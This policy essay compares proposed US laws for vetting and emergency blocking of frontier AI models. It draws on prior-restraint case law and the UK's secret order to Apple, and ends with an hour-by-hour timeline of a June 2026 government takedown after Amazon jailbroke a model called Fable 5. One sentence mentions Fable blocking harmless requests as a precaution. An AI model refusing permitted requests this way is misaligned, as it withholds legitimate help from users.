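### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed much more than Anthropic's October draft did. It outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

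David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it oversees, often because they wrote rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks has reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic gains if the government can block a model only on grounds that the company helped choose. Large developers can also afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups.

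His objection applies to some of the proposals less than others. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verification only of developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A waiting period before using the strongest models for research would hold back the leading developers most. The present arrangement is at least as open to capture, because a few large companies edited the framework in private and help to choose who gets their models early. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but the leading companies could still lobby over what the criteria should be.

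### Would an approval law survive in court?

The MONITOR Act would need the most careful drafting because, when speech is involved, American courts distrust a requirement to get permission before release more than any other form of control.

The leading case concerns films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction and laid down three rules for any such system:

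1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and must either license it or go to court.
2. Any ban before a court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed customs officers to hold allegedly obscene imports only if officials went to court within 14 days and the case normally ended within 60 days. The July FRONTIER text would not meet these rules if they applied, because it leaves it to the developer to sue and can prevent judicial review for 45 days.

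The procedural safeguards required for film censorship may not apply in full to AI vetting. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a permit system that disregards what people want to say, such as Chicago's for large gatherings in its parks, needs only clear standards and access to judicial review. A law requiring tests of whether a model can break into a power grid looks more like that system than like film censorship, but a law requiring tests for propaganda would not. Much depends on whether model weights or outputs are speech at all, which remains unresolved. The encryption rulings give developers only limited help on that question.

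The secret threshold is a problem under either approach. Courts have repeatedly rejected permit systems that leave officials free to decide as they like, and a company can't show a judge that it met a standard it has never seen. Congress could keep the test questions classified but publish the level of ability that triggers review, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help.

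Courts don't give the publication of technical information absolute protection. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case. The case supports the government's argument for an emergency power, but it also shows that a ban achieves little once others have the same information.

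The safest course for Congress would be to write the *Freedman* rules into any approval law, whether or not a court would require them. Commerce would have a fixed number of days to approve a model or ask a judge to block it, and the model would be approved if Commerce did neither. The deadline would put pressure on a small testing staff, but it would stop officials from blocking a model by delaying a decision.

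### Secret AI inside secret agencies

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, describes the agencies' own use of AI as one opaque system inside another. Even experts often can't explain why an AI model produced a particular answer, and classification hides from the public what the agency asked and what it did with the answer. Officials themselves may not know why a system marked someone as a threat, so the usual practice of asking them for reasons can fail even in a closed hearing.

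She proposes bringing more knowledgeable people inside the outer box. She wants Congress to pass a framework law for the riskiest uses, drawing on the covert action law, under which the President approves an operation and informs the intelligence committees. She also wants agency lawyers involved while engineers are designing a system, and she looks to technology companies and allied governments to put pressure on the agencies, which courts seldom do.

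AI vetting is opaque in the same two ways, since the test is classified and nobody fully understands the model. But her hope for the companies is harder to sustain after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a developer waiting for the NSA to clear its next model has even more to lose by asking awkward questions. The duty to inform Congress therefore matters more here than in her original setting.

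### Britain's judges and Apple

Britain already makes a judge approve some secret orders to technology companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to be able to hand over data, including by removing encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner, who must have held senior judicial office, has to agree that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask for a review but can't reveal that the notice exists.

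The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its users' most strongly encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering that level of encryption to new British customers, and it challenged the order in a special tribunal. In April the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users.

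If the government followed the law, a commissioner approved the original worldwide demand. The demand became narrower after a leak, a public dispute and pressure from Washington. The commissioner had heard only the government's side, as judges of the American surveillance court usually do, which makes it hard for any judge to see flaws in the case.

Approval in advance still has some value, because a minister must write down reasons that will persuade an outsider, which probably prevents some weak requests. But for an order against an AI model, the British system would need to have a security-cleared lawyer for the company present and to publish the order soon afterwards.

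### June 12 under each proposal

The following illustration assumes that each bill was in full effect on June 12, 2026, and that officials knew only what has since become public about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. None of the bills existed on that date.

| Time | What happened | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon reports the jailbreak | Commerce may order a fresh assessment from Anthropic's verifier | Probably no power to act, since researchers were testing the model |
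| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or a written finding that there is no time | None |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | A provisional order with its basis and the conditions for lifting it | If officials declare an incident anyway, a "proportionate" order |
| Sunday, 5:21 p.m. | Talks continue | No deadline | Last moment to ask for reconsideration |
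| Monday, June 15 | Technical staff meet | Four committees have the order and its basis | No deadline for telling Congress |
| Friday, June 19 | Both models still restricted | No deadline | Answer due to a Sunday request; silence means no |
| Friday, June 26 | Some organisations regain Mythos 5 | Answer due if Anthropic asked on June 12 to have the order lifted | No deadline |
| Tuesday, June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the order | Commerce publishes its reasons for lifting it | No equivalent |
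| Monday, July 27 | Fable back on sale for almost four weeks | Latest date for a provisional order to lapse | No expiry |

The FRONTIER Act might not have brought Fable back any sooner. It sets no minimum notice period, so officials could have argued that 90 minutes was enough. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Saturday, a decision would not have been due until July 13, and no court could have ruled on the evidence by June 30.

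Under the Act, Lutnick would have had to state on Friday evening why Fable threatened catastrophic harm in a single incident and what Anthropic had to fix. He would have needed separate grounds for Mythos 5, which Amazon hadn't jailbroken. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, but this might not have settled the matter, because the Act's exception for information available elsewhere excludes other AI models as a source.

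Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have made the main decision before Fable launched on June 9. A recorded approval would have settled the dispute over whether they had cleared the model. Officials would still have needed the power to suspend it when someone found a new jailbreak two days later.

The SAFE AI Act would probably have helped most by establishing the facts. Government evaluators already working inside Anthropic could have tested Amazon's technique on Thursday night and told both sides by morning whether the technique gave users access to Mythos-level hacking or only got Fable to answer harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. The two sides still disagreed about this weeks later.

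Anthropic's draft would have let the government block Fable only for an imminent risk on roughly the FRONTIER Act's scale. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed changes would have made little difference on Friday, but two weeks later a hospital could have learned from published criteria why it wasn't on Lutnick's list for Mythos 5. Under Amodei's outline, as under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would already have been on site.

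Under a rule like Britain's, a judge would have had to approve the order before 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

### Too slow for a dangerous model?

The best objection to all these steps is that a dangerous model can cause harm before the legal review is finished. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards may need only hours to attack a hospital, and officials may have only a fragment of intelligence that they can't yet explain. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can take them back.

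Although this is a good argument for letting officials act first, it is a weak one against making them justify themselves soon afterwards. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can already approve emergency monitoring at once but must apply to the court within seven days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. A similar seven-day rule would work well for AI models, with a judge reviewing the order after the danger has stopped but before the developer has lost its customers.

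Emergency powers tend to spread, as the FBI's use of exigent letters did. A bill should therefore make it hard to issue a second emergency order on the same facts and require the government to publish how many orders it issues, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Prior approval makes more sense for models with downloadable weights than for hosted ones, because a check on a downloadable model can work only before release. Yet the current framework reportedly exempts downloadable models.

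Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Its emergency power would start almost immediately, so until the rest applied, officials would have a new power to stop models without most of the testing that should inform its use.

Time was short on June 12, but a judge on call could have read a two-page explanation if anyone had written one. Most of a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic then took several hours to cut off users.
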